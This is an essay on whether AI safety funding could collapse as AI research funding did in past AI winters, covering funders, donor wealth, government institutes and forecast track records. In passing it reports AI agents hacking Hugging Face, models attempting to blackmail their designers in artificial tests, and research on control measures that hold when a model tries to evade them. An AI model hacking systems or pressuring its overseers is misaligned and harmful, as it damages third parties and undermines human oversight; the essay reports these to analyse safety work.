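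This growth partly reflects the popularity of computer science. The number of American bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from 2,388 to 15,121 a year during the 1970s, so universities needed more teachers, and some of those they hired were AI researchers. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that the University of Manchester had four AI academics when he studied there in the early 1990s, with several postdoctoral researchers and funded PhD students. None of them had won huge grants. A department like this could keep going during a winter because it didn't depend on a large research contract, but it also couldn't have built a self-driving vehicle.

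The book data seem to show the opposite of the teaching data. Mentions of AI fell steeply in the 1990s and were still falling in 2010, just before neural networks made the subject famous again. Apart from the change of names, much of the fall must come from business writers losing interest in a fashion. At the peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence".

Commercial activity also survived. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million and the number of systems in use at more than 12,000, roughly a decade after companies like Teknowledge got into trouble. Many successful AI programs were also built into larger products, where neither users nor anyone counting AI companies would notice them. The patent figures are less reliable because the patent office changed its rules on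 algorithms during the period, which made the same kind of work easier to patent.

The federal funding data are the most relevant, but they are easy to overinterpret. If the totals include Strategic Computing, federal AI funding rose every year from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, with no sign of a winter. But including the programme adds $49 million in 1984, almost exactly its entire budget for that year, so the total seems to count the programme's computer hardware as AI. Without Strategic Computing, funding nearly tripled between 1984 and 1987 and then fell by about 4 percent.

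The figures stop before the worst of Schwartz's cuts to basic AI research. In the 1990s, DARPA's information sciences budget, which covered basic research in AI, software and microelectronics, shrank by more than a third in five years, before allowing for inflation. This suggests real losses for basic AI research. But DARPA also funded AI through applied programmes, including one on intelligent systems and software that received roughly $60 million in 1995. Researchers with a military application could therefore still find substantial funding, even as money for work on general principles declined.

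All of these figures except the book data are American or come from American organizations, so they don't cover countries such as South Korea, where AI funding kept growing.

### Hype outside AI

Other technologies have also gone through excitement and disappointment. In his slides, Haigh describes the "management information system", a term that business experts coined in 1959. Its promoters imagined a computer system that would give every manager all of a company's information at once, including forecasts. Other fashionable names followed. Companies kept buying computers to manage their information, so spending on the technology could grow even as a particular vision of it went out of fashion.

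Haigh thinks the closest parallel to AI is the "cashless society", which was popular in the 1970s and again in the 1990s and 2010s. Like AI, the phrase names a goal but not a method, so people can attach it to a new technology when the old one disappoints. This helps explain why the name "AI" could return after the winter. But these examples concern the popularity of ideas and don't show what happened to research budgets.

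Hydrogen cars are a better example of what can happen to public money. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on research into cars powered by hydrogen fuel cells. Six years later, hardly any were on the road. The new energy secretary, Steven Chu, proposed ending funding for fuel cell development for vehicles, but Congress voted to continue it.

Chu and Schwartz were both scientists who had recently taken charge of a budget and doubted that a much-publicized technology would work soon. But Congress could overrule Chu, whereas Schwartz could cut individual AI projects inside DARPA without asking anyone outside the agency. Machine translation had three sponsors in 1966, which should have given it some protection, but they had all asked the same committee for advice, so one unfavourable judgment reached all three at the same time.

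## How AI safety funding depends on forecasts of rapid progress

AI safety has more sponsors than machine translation had in 1966, but one of them, Coefficient Giving, supplies over half of the money from the main philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. ARPA had a similar but more dominant role in funding early AI.

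AI safety funding can depend on forecasts of rapid progress in three ways. A grantmaker may give more because it believes powerful AI is coming soon. A donor may own shares in AI companies, which are worth more when investors expect rapid progress. A government may pay for an institute because ministers think AI will soon matter for security or economic power. One source of funding can fail without the others, since share prices can crash while AI keeps improving, and a new minister can lose interest.

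### Who pays, and how much

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, reports the funder's commitments to technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). These were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend).

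Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders, including Coefficient and Manifund itself, a platform for public grant proposals. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher because it counts every published grant from two of Coefficient's funds. Many of its other figures are estimates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and at one point aimed for $200 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn began funding in 2019, gave $35 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of that year's money went to AI.

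The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund expects about $250 million from it in 2026. This estimate is one of the least certain on the list. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not named the recipients by 1 November. That category also includes work that AI safety usually doesn't, such as defences against disease outbreaks and the effects of AI on young people. The part closest to AI safety, which OpenAI calls AI model safety, includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

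Britain is the main government funder of AI safety. Its science and technology ministry, DSIT, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop.

The largest gap in any total of AI safety funding is the AI companies' own spending. In 2023, the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together probably cost between $19 million and $54 million a year, based on rough guesses about team sizes and salaries. The first three companies have grown enormously since, so that range is not a useful estimate for 2026. Some of what companies give to outsiders is easier to see. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research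 on the safety and security of AI agents.

| Year | Funder | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | Published AI safety grants | Its grants database |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $33 million | All causes, mostly AI | Manifund |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Technical research, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
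| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41 million | All causes, mostly AI | Manifund |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Same categories as in 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $409 million | All published grants from two funds | Manifund |
| 2025 | Seven other funders | About $157 million | AI safety grants, partly estimated | Manifund |
| 2025/26 | UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Whole budget | DSIT |
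| Fiscal 2026 | CAISI | $10 million | Money from Congress | FedScoop |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Estimate, including wider "resilience" work | Manifund |
| 2026 | Eleven other funders | About $600 million | Expected grants, partly estimated | Manifund |

Manifund's figures total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, which makes Coefficient's share about 72 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. Including the British and American institutes lowers its 2025 share to roughly 62 percent. These shares are slightly uncertain because some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient funds an organization that makes its own grants.

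A broader definition makes Coefficient look much less dominant. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to fight climate change in 2023 ($9 to $15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be between 22 and 37 percent. But this total is hard to reconcile with Manifund's, which is only $566 million a year later, so it presumably includes many donors that Manifund leaves out. In the same article, Coefficient says that it and its main donor provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money.

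*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to give where their money does the most good), compares Coefficient's position in some causes to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, but acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders. Those funders are not entirely separate, however, since Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

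### The reasons grantmakers give

Coefficient's 2026 post begins its case for giving more by warning that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, "may arrive soon". The author had come to expect it sooner because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software with little help, the leading companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. But the author is uncertain about these projections and thinks "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines."

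This qualification is believable because Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, long before most experts thought transformative AI was close. It also had good reason to know how badly AI forecasts can go wrong, because Luke Muehlhauser, now one of its AI grantmakers, investigated the old forecasts for it in 2016.

AI timelines seem to affect how much Coefficient gives, and how fast, more than whether it gives at all. It has shortened its investigations, and most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. One team focuses on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge between different arrival dates.

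Timelines also affect what kind of work Coefficient pays for. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for new staff at Coefficient, says that "as our AI timelines shorten" its grantmakers are spending more time designing new organizations and finding people to run them. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. If progress turned out slow, Coefficient could go back to waiting for good applications without abandoning the field.

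Much of what it funds would be useful whenever transformative AI arrived:

- Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, lets evaluators measure whether a model that already exists could help with cyberattacks. LAB-Bench does something similar for biology.
- Theorem, a start-up, is developing ways to prove mathematically that code written by AI does what it should.
- The think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security have studied how to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
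- Redwood Research works on safety measures that still hold if a model tries to get around them. Its chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The last example matters most because a funder who wants to prevent another attack like that doesn't need a forecast. In October 2025, Coefficient had also cited GPT-5's rating as a high risk for biological and chemical misuse, and existing models' attempts to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. However, present-day incidents could justify a smaller budget just as well as a budget of $1 billion. The growth since 2023 came while timelines were shortening, so the growth probably depends on short timelines more than the budget as a whole does.

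Coefficient's other main reason for hurrying is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready to use their donations well. Because these organizations need time to hire and plan, "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." If the donors never appear, Coefficient may have to support the grantees it helped expand on its own, even if its forecasts about AI were right.

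### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

The most important new donors would be shareholders in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, staff have also pledged shares that chief executive Dario Amodei says are worth billions, and the company is matching those pledges.

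*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, estimates the value of the pledges by Anthropic's co-founders. If each co-founder owns about 1.8 percent of Anthropic, the seven pledges are worth about $37.8 billion at the February valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

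The estimate changes with every funding round. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the previous valuation had been $183 billion, which would make the same pledges worth roughly $18 billion. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The pledges would then be worth about $90 billion, even after slight dilution from the new shares.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If a tenth does, spread evenly over ten years, AI safety would receive about $900 million a year at the May valuation, nearly as much as Coefficient gives now. At the older valuation of $183 billion, it would be about $180 million a year. The difference depends entirely on what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and those expectations depend largely on how fast AI improves and how many people pay for it.

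The money might not arrive even if Anthropic thrives. The donors may prefer to fund malaria prevention or political campaigns, or they may be slow to give. Some organizations also don't want it. METR, which tests what AI models can do, refuses money from AI companies and their executives to remain impartial. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to mobilize about $100 million in 2026, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. These policies were meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but they also partly protect the organizations from a fall in AI share prices.

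The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed. Its main asset is its stake in OpenAI, and the foundation has initially committed $25 billion to life sciences and AI resilience together. If OpenAI's value fell by half, the foundation would have to sell twice as many shares to pay for the same grants. It could also protect its medical programmes first. Fortune (2026) reported that the further funding the foundation announced in March 2026 was mainly for life sciences and health, and for reducing the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health.

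### What happens if the largest donor's assets halve

Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune in technology, so a crash in technology shares could reduce Coefficient's main source of money even though Coefficient is independent of the AI companies. A rough calculation with Manifund's 2026 figures shows how much this would matter:

1. Thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion.
2. Coefficient expects to give $1 billion, nearly all of it from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz is giving another $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled scheme. Together this is $1.034 billion, or 56 percent of the total.
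3. Assume that the couple's assets halve, that they halve their AI safety giving in response, and that nobody else changes their plans.
4. Their giving falls to $517 million and the total falls to just over $1.3 billion, a loss of about 28 percent.

The same calculation with 2025 figures gives a loss of 36 percent, because Coefficient's share was larger then. Even after a painful loss of 28 percent, the field would have more than twice its 2025 funding.

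The weakest assumption is that other donors would carry on as before. If a fall in technology shares also halved the OpenAI Foundation's grants, the total loss would rise to about 35 percent. Coefficient also says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Conversely, when another donor withdraws a dollar, the grantee has to give up a dollar of Coefficient's money too or depend on it more than it wanted.

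The couple might not cut their giving, though. Transformer's comparison implies that Moskovitz was worth around $10 billion, so $1 billion a year is about 10 percent of his wealth. If he lost half of it and kept giving the same amount, he would be giving away 20 percent a year, which he could do for a few years but not for decades. Coefficient's staff also say that money sits unused because they have too few people to investigate grants, so a moderate loss of wealth might not affect grants immediately.

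How quickly a donor should spend depends on when they expect the decisive years for AI to come. If they expect them soon, they should spend quickly, because money left over afterwards will do little good. But if transformative AI is thirty years away, a donor who spends a tenth of their fortune each year will have little left by then, unless the fortune grows about as fast. So even if Coefficient is right that most of its individual grants are worth making under long timelines, it could still have spent too much too early.

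### The FTX collapse

AI safety has already lost one major donor. The Future Fund, a charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. By August it had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety, judging by its public list of grants, including $5 million for a research assistant program called Elicit and $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment at Cornell University. The total may be too high, since the fund may not have paid every grant. But if the fund had continued at that pace for a full year, it would have given over $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

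FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Grantees still waiting for promised grants never received them, and many that had been paid after 11 August had to return the money as part of the bankruptcy. Returning a grant can be worse for a small organization than never receiving it, because the organization may already have spent the money on salaries.

Existing donors provided most of the replacement funding. Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants came to about $46 million in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million across all its causes. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calculated that funding for long-term risks, which also include pandemics and nuclear war, was still 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. AI safety funding probably recovered sooner, since Open Philanthropy's $168 million in 2024 was about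 five times what the Future Fund had awarded to AI safety. The recovery left the field more reliant on a single donor, Open Philanthropy.

The fund closed because of fraud and mismanagement at a company that did not build AI, not because an AI forecast had failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so the grantees lost their funding just as the case for their work was becoming easier to make. A fall in donors' wealth can therefore damage AI safety whether or not the field's forecasts are accurate.

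Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pathogens and has written about the coming Anthropic donations, told Transformer that they would be safer in one respect, because a court would have no reason to take back donations from legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This protects money that grantees have already received, but it doesn't help a charity that has hired staff in the expectation of future donations.

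### What governments want from their institutes

The British and American institutes depend on politicians rather than on anyone's shares. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. Many people in the field took the new names as a sign that governments were losing interest in the more distant dangers of AI.

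The budgets since then haven't collapsed. DSIT plans to give the British institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million. That is 9 percent less per year than the £66 million it had in 2025/26. With inflation of 2 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a law firm's summary of the spending plans, nevertheless counted the institute among the winners and reported that it would become an arm's length body, one step removed from ministers.

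The British institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. If the government lost interest, those backers would lose a convenient partner, so private funding could fall too.

CAISI has always been small. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, so its funding did not change when it was renamed. Congress provided this money out of $55 million for all AI research at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than ten times either figure.

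CAISI's budget may soon grow for reasons that have little to do with safety. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise it from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though NIST's laboratories as a whole would get less. The stated purpose is to speed up AI innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A bill in the House of Representatives would instead make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year.

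These reasons still assume that AI is advancing quickly. The House letter asks for money to keep America's edge in a "fast-developing technology", and the Institute for Progress wants new models to surprise the government less often. If AI stopped improving, officials would have fewer surprises to prepare for, though they would still need to test the systems companies and government departments were using. Even if AI kept improving, the argument about foreign competitors could fail, as the argument about Japan did in the 1980s, if China's AI companies fell behind.

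DARPA is also a funder again. It runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and with help from CAISI. The programme funds university research on how to understand and control AI systems and make them more reliable. Its current awards are about $1.5 million each and last one year.

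## Whether AI safety could suffer the same kind of collapse

Most funders of AI safety justify their funding by assuming that AI will keep advancing quickly. If it doesn't, they may decide that the field misled them, much as DARPA's managers did with AI. People in and around AI safety disagree about how much damage that would do and whether the risk is worth taking.

### Three positions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, thinks AI safety is exposed to this risk. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticizes people who say artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do whatever people can do) is close. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive." He also thinks such talk has already done harm by making governments want AGI more and drawing attention away from present problems such as cybercrime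 and misinformation.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the case for AI safety does not depend on how soon AGI arrives. It "isn't about imminence", he told a journalist who interviewed twenty people in the field for MIT Technology Review in December 2025 (the article's opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next thirty years, "We should have a lot of people working on this." Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was glad that AGI seemed further off: "Thank God we have more time". This differs from the AI winters, when nobody at DARPA welcomed delays to the self-driving vehicle.

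Defenders of the field add that its forecasts are probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2027 hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't arrive. But some prominent people have spoken less carefully. In August 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Atlantic for *The AI doomers are getting doomier*, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over." People can check that claim in August 2027.

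A third group thinks that excessive caution about dates is the worse mistake, because preparation would come too late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, and that a plan that needs more time than that "is not a good plan." He says the same of a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027. So he wants preparation that doesn't depend on the date, which is close to Russell's position, but he wants it much sooner.

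### What people heard

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at the leading company and then become superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if any particular one is unlikely.

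*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, warned readers about the date in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title gave the year, and most of the uncertainty was expressed elsewhere.

The year in the title was also a different kind of estimate from the ones the group published later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 50 percent after that. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median, when the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent, is the end of 2029. A newspaper that reports the most likely year first and the median a year later will announce a delay of almost three years, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

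Something like this happened in the winter of 2025–26. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets that compared the year the group had once considered most likely with a newer median or similar figure. Several also implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The group's forecasts did move later during 2025, but the outlets got the size of the change wrong. The group admits that it hadn't made its old medians easy to find.

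Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. Obsolete recounts that technical bugs and OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of its older models spoiled the launch in August 2025, and that many users thought GPT-5 was a step backward in everyday use, despite its record test scores.

Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*.

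Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints a text in which Sacks says that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. He didn't argue from a missed deadline, and none had passed. The takeoff in *AI 2027* was still more than a year away, and hardly anyone had forecast AGI for 2025.

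Sacks had a point about the competition. The AI Futures Project later conceded that it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was two months at most. But close competition in 2025 couldn't refute the predicted takeoff, which wasn't supposed to begin until AI had automated programming. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

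This resembles the AI winters in two ways. First, a field can lose an official's confidence without missing a deadline, as AI did when Schwartz turned against it at DARPA years before its most ambitious targets were due. Second, Drew McDermott worried in 1984 that failed projects would discredit uninvolved researchers. Similarly, OpenAI made the promise about GPT-5, but two officials held the disappointment against people who had mostly been warning about OpenAI.

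The parallel is much weaker for funding. Sacks and Krishnan didn't control the field's main source of funds, and Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025. Congress gave CAISI, the American testing institute, the same small amount as before.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for transformative AI would now "seem less urgent" to policymakers. By December Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". But the administration had dropped "safety" from CAISI's name in June, two months before GPT-5's launch, and California passed SB 53, the first major American AI safety law, in September, the month after the launch. The disappointment seems to have given officials who already disliked regulation a new argument against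 it, which is roughly how Britain's Science Research Council used the Lighthill report.

Later events support this reading. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Krishnan as writing in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding", which was true at the time. In 2026 many forecasters moved their dates closer again, yet President Trump rejected calls to slow down. If officials were following the forecasts, some officials should have changed their minds twice. It would be good evidence that the forecasts did matter if an internal White House paper from before August 2025 took early AGI seriously and a later one dropped the idea because of GPT-5.

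In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public a few weeks later, and many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing.

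Hubinger gave a probability and a long period, as defenders of probabilistic forecasts recommend. Human survival until 2036 wouldn't refute his 10 percent estimate, but people still doubted his motives. AI safety is exposed to such doubts in a way that early AI researchers weren't, because some of its best-known experts work for companies whose products seem more impressive when someone calls them dangerous.

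### Whether the forecasts are failing

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past forecasts, so it is possible to see how their median dates for AGI moved:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

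The 2025 delays were small compared with the earlier changes. Lifland's median moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, then about four years further away. Toner sees the same pattern across the field, where people who used to think AGI was many decades away now mostly expect it in anywhere from a few years to twenty. A critic would be at least partly right to say that a forecaster who moves a date by 29 years in four years doesn't know very much.

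In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February, the group compared the scenario's figures with what had happened. Overall, progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, but the individual results varied widely:

- **Programming tests:** the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
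- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Length of programming tasks:** progress was almost exactly on pace with a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

A pace of 65 percent implies only a short delay. The forecast put the start of the takeoff at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the speed, the same progress takes about 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The group then pushed these dates later by up to a year because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

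In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 programming scores, which were among its worst. The group also reported some clear misses. For example, the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public thinks about AI. The forecasters graded their own predictions but published the details so that others could check them.

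Other forecasters had mixed results too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a 2025 survey whose respondents overestimated the best SWE-bench score at the end of the year but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that had predicted AGI by 2027, and judged three of the essay's major predictions on track, one wrong and four undecided.

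The estimates jumped on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

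Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a large speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

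So the forecasters were seriously wrong, but in the opposite direction from the one their critics expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expected too little, predicting that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Readers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on METR's report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated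 these answers as very weak evidence.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes the strongest case against the short forecasts. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied.

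Naam and METR could both be right. They studied different companies, and AI may be improving quickly on tasks with clear answers while still struggling with messy ones. AI researchers had the same difficulty in the 1960s, when success on toy problems didn't carry over to larger ones. Today's systems, however, already do useful work, and even Naam calls their abilities impressive.

Simon's chess forecast was thirty years late. The forecasts of 2025 have so far been late by months on some measures and early on others, which isn't yet a failure of the same kind. Two dates should settle more of this:

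- **Mid-2027:** Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, expects that Anthropic's prediction will be "clearly falsified" by then. The prediction comes from a company, but many people won't distinguish between Anthropic and the wider safety field.
- **The end of 2027:** if nobody has slowed down and companies still need their human researchers, the November forecast will have been wrong. If AI is also still doing only short tasks in ordinary work, Naam's explanation will look much better than METR's.

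### What a false alarm would cost

Warning about AI too early can reduce preparation for AI that arrives later, because the people who gave the warning lose credibility. People who prefer an early warning to a late one usually overlook this. They compare only the embarrassment of being wrong with the harm of being unprepared, which makes the choice look easy.

Whether a loud warning now does more good than harm depends on how likely the dangerous systems are to arrive soon and how much later preparation would be lost if they don't. For a rough calculation, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they arrive in 2027 and a 60 percent chance that they arrive later. Assume that the warning leads to adequate preparation in the first case. In the second case, the failed warning makes people ignore later ones, and some fraction of the later preparation is lost. If preparation is worth the same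 in both cases, the warning does more good than harm if 0.4 is greater than 0.6 times that fraction, so the fraction must be below two-thirds. If the chance of early arrival is only 10 percent, the fraction must be below one-ninth.

So the strength of the argument depends on how likely someone thinks it is that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half, which is high enough to give him good reason to sound the alarm.

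The earlier cases differ widely in how much damage a false alarm did. American machine translation lost government support for about twenty years after 1966. Feigenbaum's mistaken warning about Japan seems to have done him little harm with his American funders, perhaps partly because it led them to pay for computing research that many of them already wanted.

How much safety advocates ask for therefore matters. A donor who paid for tests of existing models will still have the tests if AGI is late. Lifland and colleagues are asking for much more than that. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments imposed a pause and people later decided it had been unnecessary, they would blame those who had called for it, and AI safety research could suffer too.

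Toner warns people without predicting a year. This should damage credibility less if AGI is late, but it may also persuade fewer people to act. The best evidence would come from comparing officials after 2027 who had heard mainly dated warnings with those who had heard mainly undated ones. If both groups still support preparation, Marcus's fear will have been exaggerated.

### Incidents as a reason for funding

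By the middle of 2026 safety researchers could also point to incidents that had already happened, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for a voluntary slowdown as a response to these incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

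Existing models could still break into computers even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. In 1974 and 1987, the best AI programs were too weak to do much damage, so funders took no risk by cutting off research.

The incidents have created demand for one kind of safety work, independent evaluation. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*, in early December, that OpenAI was allowing some version of this too. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, he had reported more incidents and calls for action from senators. More demand doesn't necessarily bring more money. METR, for example, refuses payment from AI companies, so donors still have to pay for its work.

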